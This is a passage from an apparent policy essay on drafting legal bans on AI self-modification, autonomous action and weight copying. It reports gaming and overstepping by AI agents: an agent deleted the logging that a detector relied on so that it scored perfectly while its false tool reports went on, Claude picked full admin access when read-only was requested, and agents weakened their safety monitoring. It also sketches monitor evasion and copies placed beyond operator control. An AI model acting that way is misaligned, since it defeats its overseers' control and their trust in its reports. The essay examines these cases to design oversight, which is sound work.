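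The prohibition would still miss an agent that uses its legitimate access for a project of its own, unless each permission states a purpose. If an engineer gives an agent access to a computing cluster "to find the cause of the crashes", an unrelated research project exceeds the permission. This reintroduces tracing an act back to an assigned goal, but in a form that is harder to abuse, because the inspector compares the act with a written purpose instead of following a chain of reasons that the agent wrote.

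None of this restrains the research manager, who can specifically authorize the agent to train a successor with the safety monitoring off. Any principal can grant too much authority, so the law also has to name some permissions that no principal may give.

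## Defining forbidden self-modification when agents edit code all day

A law could bar any principal from permitting an AI system to modify itself. The naive clause was meant to do this, but it covered a reminder about a database in the test-suite run and missed a whole chain of successor models at the AI company. To avoid both errors, a drafter has to decide which parts of an agent the ban covers and which systems count as the agent "itself".

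*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as the pair (*θ*, *Σ*), its weights and its scaffold. That split is enough to describe an experiment, but a statute needs a finer one, because the scaffold holds both the reminder about the database and the setting that turns logging off.

### Seven layers an agent can change

| Layer | Routine change | Worrying change | What a total ban would also stop |
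|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Records which failures it has already looked into | Leaves later sessions a method for getting past a monitor | Agents that remember anything between sessions |
| Instruction files | Adds that the test database must be running | Replaces "fix the failing tests" with a broader aim | Agents that keep their own guidance up to date |
| Tool code | Writes a script that runs one test at a time | Writes a tool that sends commands around the scaffold's checks | A good deal of ordinary programming |
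| Permissions and logging | Gives up access it no longer needs | Gives itself administrator access, or stops the log | Very little |
| Tests a model must pass | Repairs a test that crashes | Deletes a test the model fails | Automated upkeep of tests |
| Weights | Retrains a spam filter on last night's mail | Trains a copy of its own model to hide mistakes | Systems that learn in use, and agents that train small models for customers |
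| Training of a successor | Restarts a crashed training job | Chooses the new model's data and reward with nobody checking | Most AI research at the largest laboratories |

A total ban interferes least with ordinary work when it covers permissions, logging and the tests a model must pass. An agent that repairs software rarely needs to change these, and when it does, a person can usually make the change in a few minutes. The possible harm from letting agents change them is large. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A separate automated check stopped it. In OpenAI's October incidents, agents weakened their safety monitoring while following routine coding instructions.

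*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, draws the line in nearly the same place. It rates the typical risk at each layer as low for revising an answer, moderate for reusable skills, high for weights, and higher still for the procedure that finds and judges improvements. Separately, it lists parts an agent should never be able to write to, including its permissions, the rules for evaluating it, the audit records and the shutdown mechanism.

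A ban on self-modification has to go by what an edit does, because file names are a poor guide to that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a settings file of commands it may run without asking. Anthropic considers adding one line that lets it run any Python program practically equivalent to letting it run anything, since a Python program can issue any other command. The ban should therefore cover any edit that lets the agent do more, or lets people see less of what it does, whichever file the edit is in.

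The ban should be limited to the permissions and logs used to oversee the agent and its helpers, and the tests for any model it works on, because some companies use agents to administer staff accounts, and those agents change permissions all day. The ban should not cover the developer's failing tests, because they check software rather than a model, and the agent may have good reason to correct a test that is wrong.

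### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A drafter might also forbid changes to a model's weights but allow changes to its scaffold. Experiments since 2025 show how much an agent could still improve under that rule.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrote its own program while the model underneath stayed fixed. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers replaced them with trials. They began with an archive of one agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and repeated this loop 80 times:

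1. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own past attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent.

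The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The new features were mostly good engineering, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, wrote every modification, the gains tapered off early.

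The rewritten scaffold also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in writing it. The model solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the new one. A ban on changing weights would have allowed all of this, because Zhang and colleagues left rewriting the training script to future work.

These figures are out of date as scores. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran a simple agent that did not modify itself. With a newer Claude Sonnet, it solved 71–75% of 55 tasks from a related benchmark in up to four rounds, though those tasks were probably easier than the full set.

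In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not. The researchers scored agents on avoiding this, using a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's log. One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and the false reports continued. This kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see the detector's code. Removing the logging code would violate a ban on changing the tests, but not a ban limited to changing weights.

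Later systems extend the same idea. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. The reason, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another successor, is that an agent's current score does not always predict how well it will improve itself. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, rewrites its tools while it works on a task. This makes a prohibition harder to draft, because an ordinary coding agent that writes itself a small script partway through a job is doing much the same thing.

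*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. The agents added lasting memory and performance tracking, and what they learned about improving agents for paper review and robotics carried over to grading mathematics. The model stayed fixed, and so did the evaluation in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, but they think a fully self-referential system should, in principle, be able to change its own evaluation. Banning such changes would therefore rule out some future research, but very little of what these teams have done so far.

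### How far a fixed model can go

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the gains from scaffold changes are limited. If the score for an agent's work starts at *V*₀ and cannot exceed a ceiling *B*, the total gain cannot exceed *B* − *V*₀. With a start of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.9, an agent can gain 0.05 per round for at most ten rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

A new tool may increase what an agent can do. For example, an agent that writes a script for isolating tests can check repairs that it could not check before. But if the weights stay fixed, there is presumably a limit to what any scaffold could get out of the model. If so, a ban on changing weights limits how capable the agent can eventually become, but not how suddenly it improves.

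The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested the premise that new scaffolds raise the ceiling in this way. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues designed an experiment to test it but did not run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's jump from 20% to 50% gives the premise some support, but it measured success on single attempts, and the original agent might have solved many of the same tasks given hundreds of tries. The field data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are also inconclusive. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, changes usually got smaller as the session went on, but the same was true of 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed.

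Their practical point holds even if the theory is wrong. The large developers' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training events, so an agent can rewrite a scaffold between assessments without triggering a new one. A law could leave tool code unrestricted and still require a company to retest a model after a major rewrite of its scaffold.

### Whose weights count as "itself"

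An AI system can obey a ban on changing its own weights without trying to, because training normally reads one file of weights and writes another, leaving the model that started the training unchanged.

Suppose a company runs two copies of one model, A and B. On Monday A trains B to write better training code. On Tuesday the improved B trains A, and they keep alternating. By Friday both have improved several times, though neither has changed its own weights. One running copy would be enough, since A could train a copy of itself and hand over the job when the copy is ready.

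*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self improving AI" in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied the logs of an agent that ran on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and chose at each step either to rewrite the agent's scaffold or to train its weights. One task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50% through scaffold changes and then to 70.1% through training. The scaffold changes contributed more, but training began only after they had stopped helping, so the split might have been different in another order.

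Claude's weights never changed. Strictly speaking, neither did the original weights of gpt-oss-120b, because the training produced an adapter, a small set of extra learned numbers added to the model. A system that its makers call self-improving would therefore comply with a ban on AI systems changing their own weights.

A drafter could extend "itself" to related models, but there are several degrees of relation:

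- A fine-tuned copy starts from the old weights and gets some further training, so most of its numbers are close to the original's.
- A distilled model is a new and usually smaller model that learns by imitating another model's answers. It need not share any numbers with its teacher.
- A successor may have a new design and start from random numbers, even if the older model wrote most of its training code.

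Defining "itself" by descent from the same weights would cover A, B and the adapter, but not a distilled model or a successor trained from scratch. Counting training on a model's outputs as descent would cover distillation, but also almost every new model, because the public web now contains so much AI-written text. The Beijing statement's phrase about new systems "of similar or greater abilities" does not depend on descent. It covers siblings and successors and leaves out most distilled models, but, as with any capability rule, a company would learn only after training whether the rule covered a model.

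A simpler rule would drop the word "itself" and name what an AI system may not change. It could cover the weights, training process and tests of any model above a stated amount of training compute, whichever system makes the change. Two models above that threshold could then train neither themselves nor each other without meeting the rule's conditions. Spam filters would fall far below the threshold, but so would many specialised models, including some that might worry people, which is the usual drawback of using compute as a proxy.

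### Approval that nobody reads

Most of the proposed bans forbid self-modification only "without human approval" or words to that effect. Anthropic similarly defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously" designing and developing its successor. A single human approval takes a project outside that definition, so it matters how much scrutiny that approval involves.

Data from Claude Code suggest that a user's approval is often a weak safeguard. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, though most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers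 refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also risked nothing of their own, and might have been more careful with their employer's database. But even if real developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half. A law that required approval for every edit would add more prompts and probably make each approval less careful.

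Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, since a developer may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

A statute could also specify what an approver must know. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. An inspector could test this by picking an approved change and asking the person who signed it what the change does, what could go wrong and why the evidence was good enough. The research manager would not be able to explain what the change does.

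The recommendation about AI assessments is harder to follow. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, an automated Claude reviewer now checks all proposed code changes at Anthropic. An employee may well approve a change because the reviewer found nothing wrong. Forbidding that reliance would mean giving up a check that catches far more than people do, at least for dangerous commands. A law could allow automated review for most edits and require an informed human decision only for a short list of them.

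### Measuring work "without human review"

The estimate of AI use "without human review" in the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act comes close to measuring the problem, but the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "review" or specify what to count.

The share of AI-written code that goes without human review can depend heavily on whether it is counted by changes or by lines. Suppose a laboratory accepts 1,000 AI-written changes in a week, 900 of them 10 lines long and 100 of them 500 lines long, and employees read only the long ones. Then 90% of the changes went without human review, but only about 15% of the lines (9,000 out of 59,000). If the employees spent only ten seconds on each long change, they didn't really review those either, and the unreviewed share is close to 100% on either count.

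The timing of review also matters. IT之家 reports that automated systems at Anthropic flagged only one or two in every thousand agent activities for a closer look, and that people read a tiny fraction of those. Nearly everything went unreviewed if "review" means that a person examined what the agent did step by step, but the unreviewed share could be much lower if it means that an engineer looked over the finished code. Adobe's merchandising team, for example, lets agents run under automatic checks and has engineers review the completed changes.

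Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that could make the estimate less arbitrary. The easiest to collect include:

- a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none;
- the time researchers spend on oversight;
- a survey of how far AI took part in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start, and how closely people oversaw it.

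The permission list shows what AI systems may do without review, and the time records show whether people could plausibly have reviewed the rest. If a team approved 50,000 lines of code in a week and logged two hours of review, it would have had to read about seven lines a second.

Neither metric measures whether the review did any good. Chan and colleagues suggest testing that by comparing the defect rates of AI-written work at different levels of oversight. If carefully reviewed code fails as often as unread code, the reviewers may be wasting their time. But the comparison is the most laborious metric on the list, and it can mislead because sensible companies send their riskiest changes to their most careful reviewers. A more direct method is to have an AI system attempt sabotage in a sealed copy of the company's workflow and count how often the oversight system catches it.

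Estimates of how much code went unread may be good enough for a disclosure duty, but no developer should face prosecution over a figure that could be 15% or 90% depending on the method of counting.

### Sorting changes by consequence

Researchers can decide in advance which changes need review, instead of measuring how much review every change received. Ginns and colleagues describe one way to do this, writing about a December 2026 proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Before an AI system starts a research project, human researchers sort its expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. Changes that are harder to reverse, such as changes to the training process that would produce the next model or to the evaluations used to judge it, need a written case and human sign-off. Creating or promoting a successor always needs a person's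 approval.

Sorting changes by consequence corrects some odd results of sorting them by layer. Yang's ranking puts all changes to weights in the high-risk group, including a spam filter's nightly update. It puts changes to memory near the bottom, although a note containing instructions for later sessions to get around a monitor could do more harm than that update. Under the think tank's approach, the spam filter update is routine, but the note should not be treated as routine.

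The entire test-suite run would count as routine if the project were payroll software. If the project were a laboratory's training program, each edit would have to be judged separately. Changing how the program filters its training data affects what the next model learns, but fixing a test that crashes because a folder has moved does not. A company could make the distinction checkable by listing the files that determine what a model learns and how the company evaluates it, and requiring a written justification for any edit to them.

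That list could still cover too much. Researchers constantly test changes to training in small experiments and abandon most of them. If every experiment needed a written case, people would soon sign cases as carelessly as developers click through prompts. It would be better to let agents experiment freely on small models and require a written case only when a change is about to enter the training run for a model the company intends to use. One case could then cover a hundred experiments and use their results as evidence.

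The company's own researchers sort changes into tiers, and they have an interest in calling a change routine. A law could therefore define the top tier and let companies add to it but not remove anything. Companies could also split a large change into many small ones, as they could split upgrades to avoid Amodei's wait, so an inspector should compare the training process with the version in the last approved case.

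The research manager would have to explain in writing why the successor should be trained with safety monitoring switched off. An agent could draft a persuasive explanation in seconds, and a busy colleague could sign it unread. No written explanation, however good, should be enough to make such a change legal.

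## Defining forbidden autonomous action and self-copying

The last part of the naive clause forbids AI systems to "act without human approval". It accounts for 14 of the inspector's 27 breaches because it treats autonomy as all-or-nothing, although in practice a developer can let an agent act alone to almost any degree.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role, and show how one agent would handle the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at each level:

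1. Operator. The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code, but does nothing until the user accepts.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
3. Consultant. The agent does the work over long stretches and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
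4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
5. Observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels of autonomy. A very capable agent can therefore run at low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak agent can run at high autonomy on a simple job. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. A ban on high autonomy would cover that agent, but might not cover one that can access a company's bank account and occasionally stops to ask a question.

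The scale would need changes before legislators could use it in a statute. Its "user" may be another AI system, so the agent in the test-suite run counts as the user of its three helpers and could approve whatever they do. The run is also hard to classify. The agent never asked for anything, which fits level 5, but the developer could have sent it new instructions at any time, which level 5 rules out.

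### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate, which other developers and agents could read. A law could then require, for example, that agents handling hospital records be certified at level 3 or lower.

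A certificate would apply only to a particular model, prompts, tools and working environment. If any of these change, the developer may have to renew it, though Feng and colleagues expect renewal to be faster for minor updates. The agent that added a note about the test database changed its own prompts, so on a strict reading its certificate would no longer apply.

The proposed test is also weak. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, a user gives it more help each round until it succeeds. This measures how much help an agent needs, so a clumsy agent that never asks permission could get a low autonomy rating because it fails. The level may also be a poor measure of risk. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

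### The same two projects on four scales

Lassiter and Bent compare this scale with three others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation to rank agents by how much they can do without oversight. Morris and colleagues rank the AI's role, from a tool up to a fully autonomous agent. The OECD ranks actions by how far they depend on a person's consent. The terms can confuse drafters, because "consultant" means the AI system on Morris and colleagues' scale and the human on Feng and colleagues'.

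The table places the test-suite run and the research manager's chain of successors on each scale. Some of the placements are debatable.

| Scale | Test-suite run | Research manager's project |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (5 levels) | 4: does every task in certain circumstances | 3: relies on a person for critical decisions |
| Morris and colleagues (5 levels) | 4 or 5: AI drives the work, or is fully autonomous | 4: AI drives the work with human guidance |
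| Feng and colleagues (5 levels) | 4 or 5: user approves or only observes | 4: user approves |
| OECD (4 levels) | 3 or 4: acts unless stopped, or with no human involved | 2: acts only after a person approves |

The manager's project never ranks above the chore on these scales, because the manager approves every stage, even if they don't read it. On the OECD's scale, the project has "low-action autonomy", one step above a system that only gives advice. A ban on the top levels of these scales would be more likely to stop the developer than the manager.

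### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers would ban only the highest level of autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks it poses to them. They collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys and research, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. For each value, they considered how the benefits and risks change as autonomy rises. More autonomy could raise or lower efficiency, since an accurate agent would save more time but an inaccurate one would create more problems. For privacy, safety and security, they conclude that more autonomy means more risk.

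Mitchell and colleagues use a scale that runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that "creates & executes new code". Below the top level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code could cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

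They also answer the argument that full autonomy is worth the risk because artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that even such a system should stay under some human control. Feng and colleagues raise a more difficult objection, which is that when people intervene in material too complex for them to understand, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Feng and colleagues still think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see room for careful development in sealed environments.

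Mitchell and colleagues base their case against full autonomy on reasoning about published claims, and they did not measure how much harm agents do at each level of autonomy. Harm plausibly increases with autonomy, but the special importance they give to writing code is less convincing. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, which would require only a payment function and no new code.

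Mitchell and colleagues' label for their top level also fits the test-suite run, in which an agent writes code and runs it. Their definition covers only agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to one project folder would not qualify. A drafter who borrowed the label without the definition would ban coding agents, which Mitchell and colleagues do not ask for. They treat splitting a goal into subtasks as something agents at any level generally do.

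The phrase "fully autonomous" has no shared meaning, even among opponents of full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues use it for AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, while Feng and colleagues use it for an agent that its user can only watch or switch off. An agent could fit either description without fitting the other.

### Why a sliding scale gives no legal boundary

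Laws often set limits on things that vary continuously. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful even though driving at 51 is hardly different from driving at 50, because drivers and police can both measure speed. Autonomy has no comparable unit of measurement, and it varies within a single job. For example, an agent may edit files freely but stop to ask for a password.

An agent's level of autonomy can also depend on what people nearby are doing. When the developer left for the meeting, the run might have moved from "human-on-the-loop" to "human-out-of-the-loop" on the OECD's scale, although the agent and its work had not changed. Harm also doesn't depend only on how long an agent runs unsupervised, since it can safely sort files for a week or empty an account in a second. A law should therefore name what an agent may not do alone instead of setting a maximum level of autonomy.

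### Tying autonomy to a named function

U.S. military rules on autonomous weapons already work this way. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

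The definition covers two functions, selecting and engaging targets. A weapon may track and identify possible targets, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target. The Congressional Research Service observes that these definitions depend on the operator's role in targeting decisions, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

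The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber capabilities. It allows autonomous weapons but generally requires three senior officials to approve one before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve it before use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment.

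The European Union's AI Act uses the word "autonomy" much more broadly. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", so even a spam filter can qualify. Autonomy helps determine whether the Act applies, while many of the stricter duties depend on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants. Banning autonomy in this sense would come close to banning AI. A ban modelled on the directive might instead prohibit AI systems from transferring more than $1,000 without a person's approval, a rule the test-suite run would not break.

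The directive also shows how a definition of this kind can be ambiguous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on Just Security, describes a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but whose operator must still approve each attack. The drone could count as autonomous because of what it can do, or as semi-autonomous because of how people use it. This ambiguity is tolerable in a rule that leads to a review, but a rule that can send someone to prison should cover only what a system actually does.

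The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security asks what drones may attack if the formation scatters before they arrive. Approvals for software can also go out of date. If a developer lets an agent delete 14 named files and a colleague then saves new work in one of them, the approval should lapse for that file. An approval to delete "anything we don't need" should not count.

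Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the current directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", but still defines an operator as a person. An AI law needs a similar definition so that one agent cannot approve another's actions.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets should count as a weapon system, not only the drone that delivers the force. A drafter of AI rules faces the same problem when an agent writes a script that sends money, and the rule should treat the agent as having sent it.

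### A list of acts that need approval

A drafter can turn this into a general rule by listing acts that an agent may not perform without a person's approval. The obvious candidates are irreversible acts, spending money and gaining new access, but each needs a more exact definition than one might expect.

Almost any action is irreversible in some sense, so a workable definition would count an action as reversible if the operator could restore the previous state within a day, using copies that existed before the action. The agent's edits to the eight project files would then be reversible if the project keeps old versions, as most do, but deleting the only backup would not be. Messages to outsiders need a separate rule, because they can't be unsent and a customer-service agent sends them all day. The operator could approve a type of message and a daily maximum in advance.

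Limits on spending also have to allow for routine costs, because each step an agent takes uses computing power that someone pays for. The law could let the operator set a budget for each job and require approval only above it. The budget should cover total spending, including by the agent's helpers. If it applied only to each payment, an agent with a $25 limit could make 50 payments of $20.

New access means access to anything the agent could not open when the job began, such as an account or another machine. Giving a helper only permissions the agent already has does not count as new access, but using a working password the agent happened to find does count.

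Feng and colleagues ask how an agent can reliably know which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. A law should require the scaffold to hold back listed acts until a person approves them, rather than depend on the agent's judgement. This is fairly easy for payments and logins, which already pass through systems that can refuse them. It is harder for irreversible acts, because a short command can have effects that its text doesn't show.

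The test-suite run contains nothing on the list, as long as the night-time rerun stays within the budget. To see how much time approvals might take, suppose one of the failing tests also needs a database password the agent does not have. Suppose too that the agent issues 240 commands, mostly to read files and run tests, and that each approval request takes two minutes of the developer's time, including the time to get back to other work. These numbers are illustrative.

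| What needs approval | Requests | Developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | 240 | 8 hours |
| The inspector's 14 acts, plus the password | 15 | 30 minutes |
| Listed acts only | 1 | 2 minutes |

Even at 15 seconds per request, the developer would spend an hour approving every command. The delays could matter more. Under either of the stricter rules, the agent would soon stop and wait for the meeting to end. If it had to ask again before a rerun at 2 a.m. and the developer arrived at 9, it would lose another seven hours. With the short list, it could work on everything except the test that needs the password. The developer is also more likely to read the requests if there are fewer of them, since people tend to approve long streams of prompts without reading them.

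A list will not cover every kind of harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which each seem safe could combine in harmful ways. An agent that weakened a program through a long series of plausible edits might never do anything on the list, so the company would still need other ways to check its work.

### Copies the operator cannot stop

Copying needs a separate definition, because a rule about "self-copying" could cover several different events. When the agent in the test-suite run starts three helpers, it normally copies no weights, because the helpers exchange text with the same model on the provider's servers. When a service gains customers, an ordinary program loads the weights onto more machines, perhaps hundreds in a day. After a disk failure, staff restore the weights from a backup, possibly in another city. People fear a different event, in which a model places its weights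 on a machine its operator does not control, so that the copy can keep running after the operator has shut down everything else.

The dangerous event differs from the routine ones in where the copy is, who authorised it and whether the operator can stop it. The number of copies and their accuracy don't distinguish them, because scaling a service also produces many perfect copies. A ban on systems that "replicate", the word in the Global Call's example, therefore describes scaling better than it describes the helpers.

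None of these conditions is enough by itself. If the law restricted only where copies could run, an agent could leave one unnoticed on an idle machine in the operator's own building. If it required only authorization, a reckless manager could approve a copy anywhere. If it required only that the operator be able to stop the copy, an agent could put one on a stranger's server.

The law should therefore require all three. An AI system would not be allowed to place a usable copy of a model's weights on a machine, or cause another program to do so, unless:

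- the operator controls the machine;
- a person with authority over both the weights and the machine has approved copies there;
- the operator can promptly stop the copy.

The rule would apply to any model above a compute threshold, whichever system makes the copy, so nobody would have to decide whether a model is copying "itself". Approval can be given in advance if it has limits. For example, an engineer could let the scaling program use up to 500 machines in two named data centres.

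| Event | Operator controls the machine | Authorised person approved | Operator can stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts three helpers | – | – | – | Allowed, because it copies no weights |
| Service adds machines within its limit | Yes | Yes, in advance | Yes | Allowed |
| Software restores a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Agent leaves a copy on an idle company machine | Yes | No | Only once someone finds it | Forbidden |
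| Manager orders a copy onto an outside machine with no off-switch | No | No, since the manager has no authority over it | No | Forbidden |
| Agent places a copy on a stranger's server | No | No | No | Forbidden |

"Operator" should mean whoever runs a given copy of a model, which is not always the company that made the model. If a hospital buys a model to run on its own computers and an agent installs it there, the hospital is the operator and can switch the copy off. The same applies to a hobbyist whose agent installs a model that anyone may download. An agent that published a company's private weights would break the rule, because nobody could then stop every copy. A legislature that wants to let companies publish weights could require a named person to carry out the publication.

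"Promptly" also needs a number. The directive describes operator-supervised weapons as ones that people can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but that is hard to judge in advance for software. A limit in minutes would be clearer. The condition does not restrict how long an agent may work alone, since even Feng and colleagues' level 5 has an off-switch.

An agent might also set up only its scaffold on an outside machine while the model stayed on the provider's servers. That would not count as copying weights, but it would need approval as new access. The provider could stop the agent by closing the account.

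Operators may also lose track of copies that were lawful when they made them. If a company restores a backup to a spare machine and forgets about it, the company's off-switch may not reach that copy. The law should require operators to keep a current list of every machine that holds the weights.

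## Finding a test an inspector can apply

An inspector can enforce the rule on copying weights by comparing the operator's list of machines with the machines that hold the weights. A ban on self-improvement is harder to enforce, because nobody can walk through a data center and see how much of the research an AI system is doing on its own. Such a ban needs an operational test, meaning a measurement or procedure an inspector can use to determine whether someone has broken the rule.

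A test for AI autonomy should be repeatable, hard to game, usable before harm occurs, and relevant to the risk. The roadside breath test for alcohol is a good model. Two officers who test the same driver get nearly the same reading, the driver can't easily fake it, and the officer can get it before a crash. The reading is relevant because drivers crash more often the more they have drunk. A test that lacks even one of these qualities can be useless. Training compute, for example, is easy to count in advance, but the count is the same whether people or agents directed the training.

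Most published measurements describe a model or a whole company. A government can use them to decide when to tighten its rules, but an inspector who suspects a breach needs to know what happened in a particular agent run.

### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR, the nonprofit that catalogued agent incidents, produces the best-known measurement. It records how long skilled people take to finish a large set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take an engineer about five hours. The five hours are the engineer's working time, not how long the model takes or how long it can work alone.

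METR's tasks are nearly too short to measure recent models. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks, and that researchers often guessed how long those would take people instead of timing them. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A legal limit of 20 hours would fall inside both intervals, so nobody could say with confidence whether either model exceeded it.

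METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and warned in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

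Those results matter for a ban on self-improvement because a system that ran AI research alone would have to judge which ideas deserve an experiment. A model with a very long horizon in software could still direct research poorly, and one with a modest horizon could do a lot of harm if a laboratory ran thousands of copies of it.

The time horizon is useful as a trigger for stricter rules because an outside body can measure it before a company puts a model to work, and can keep the tasks secret so that nobody trains for them. But an inspector cannot use it to detect a breach, because the developer with the failing tests and the research manager may both be using the same model, with the same horizon.

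### How much faster AI research is going

A government could instead measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR tried this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with more access than outsiders normally get.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so two models can be compared on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

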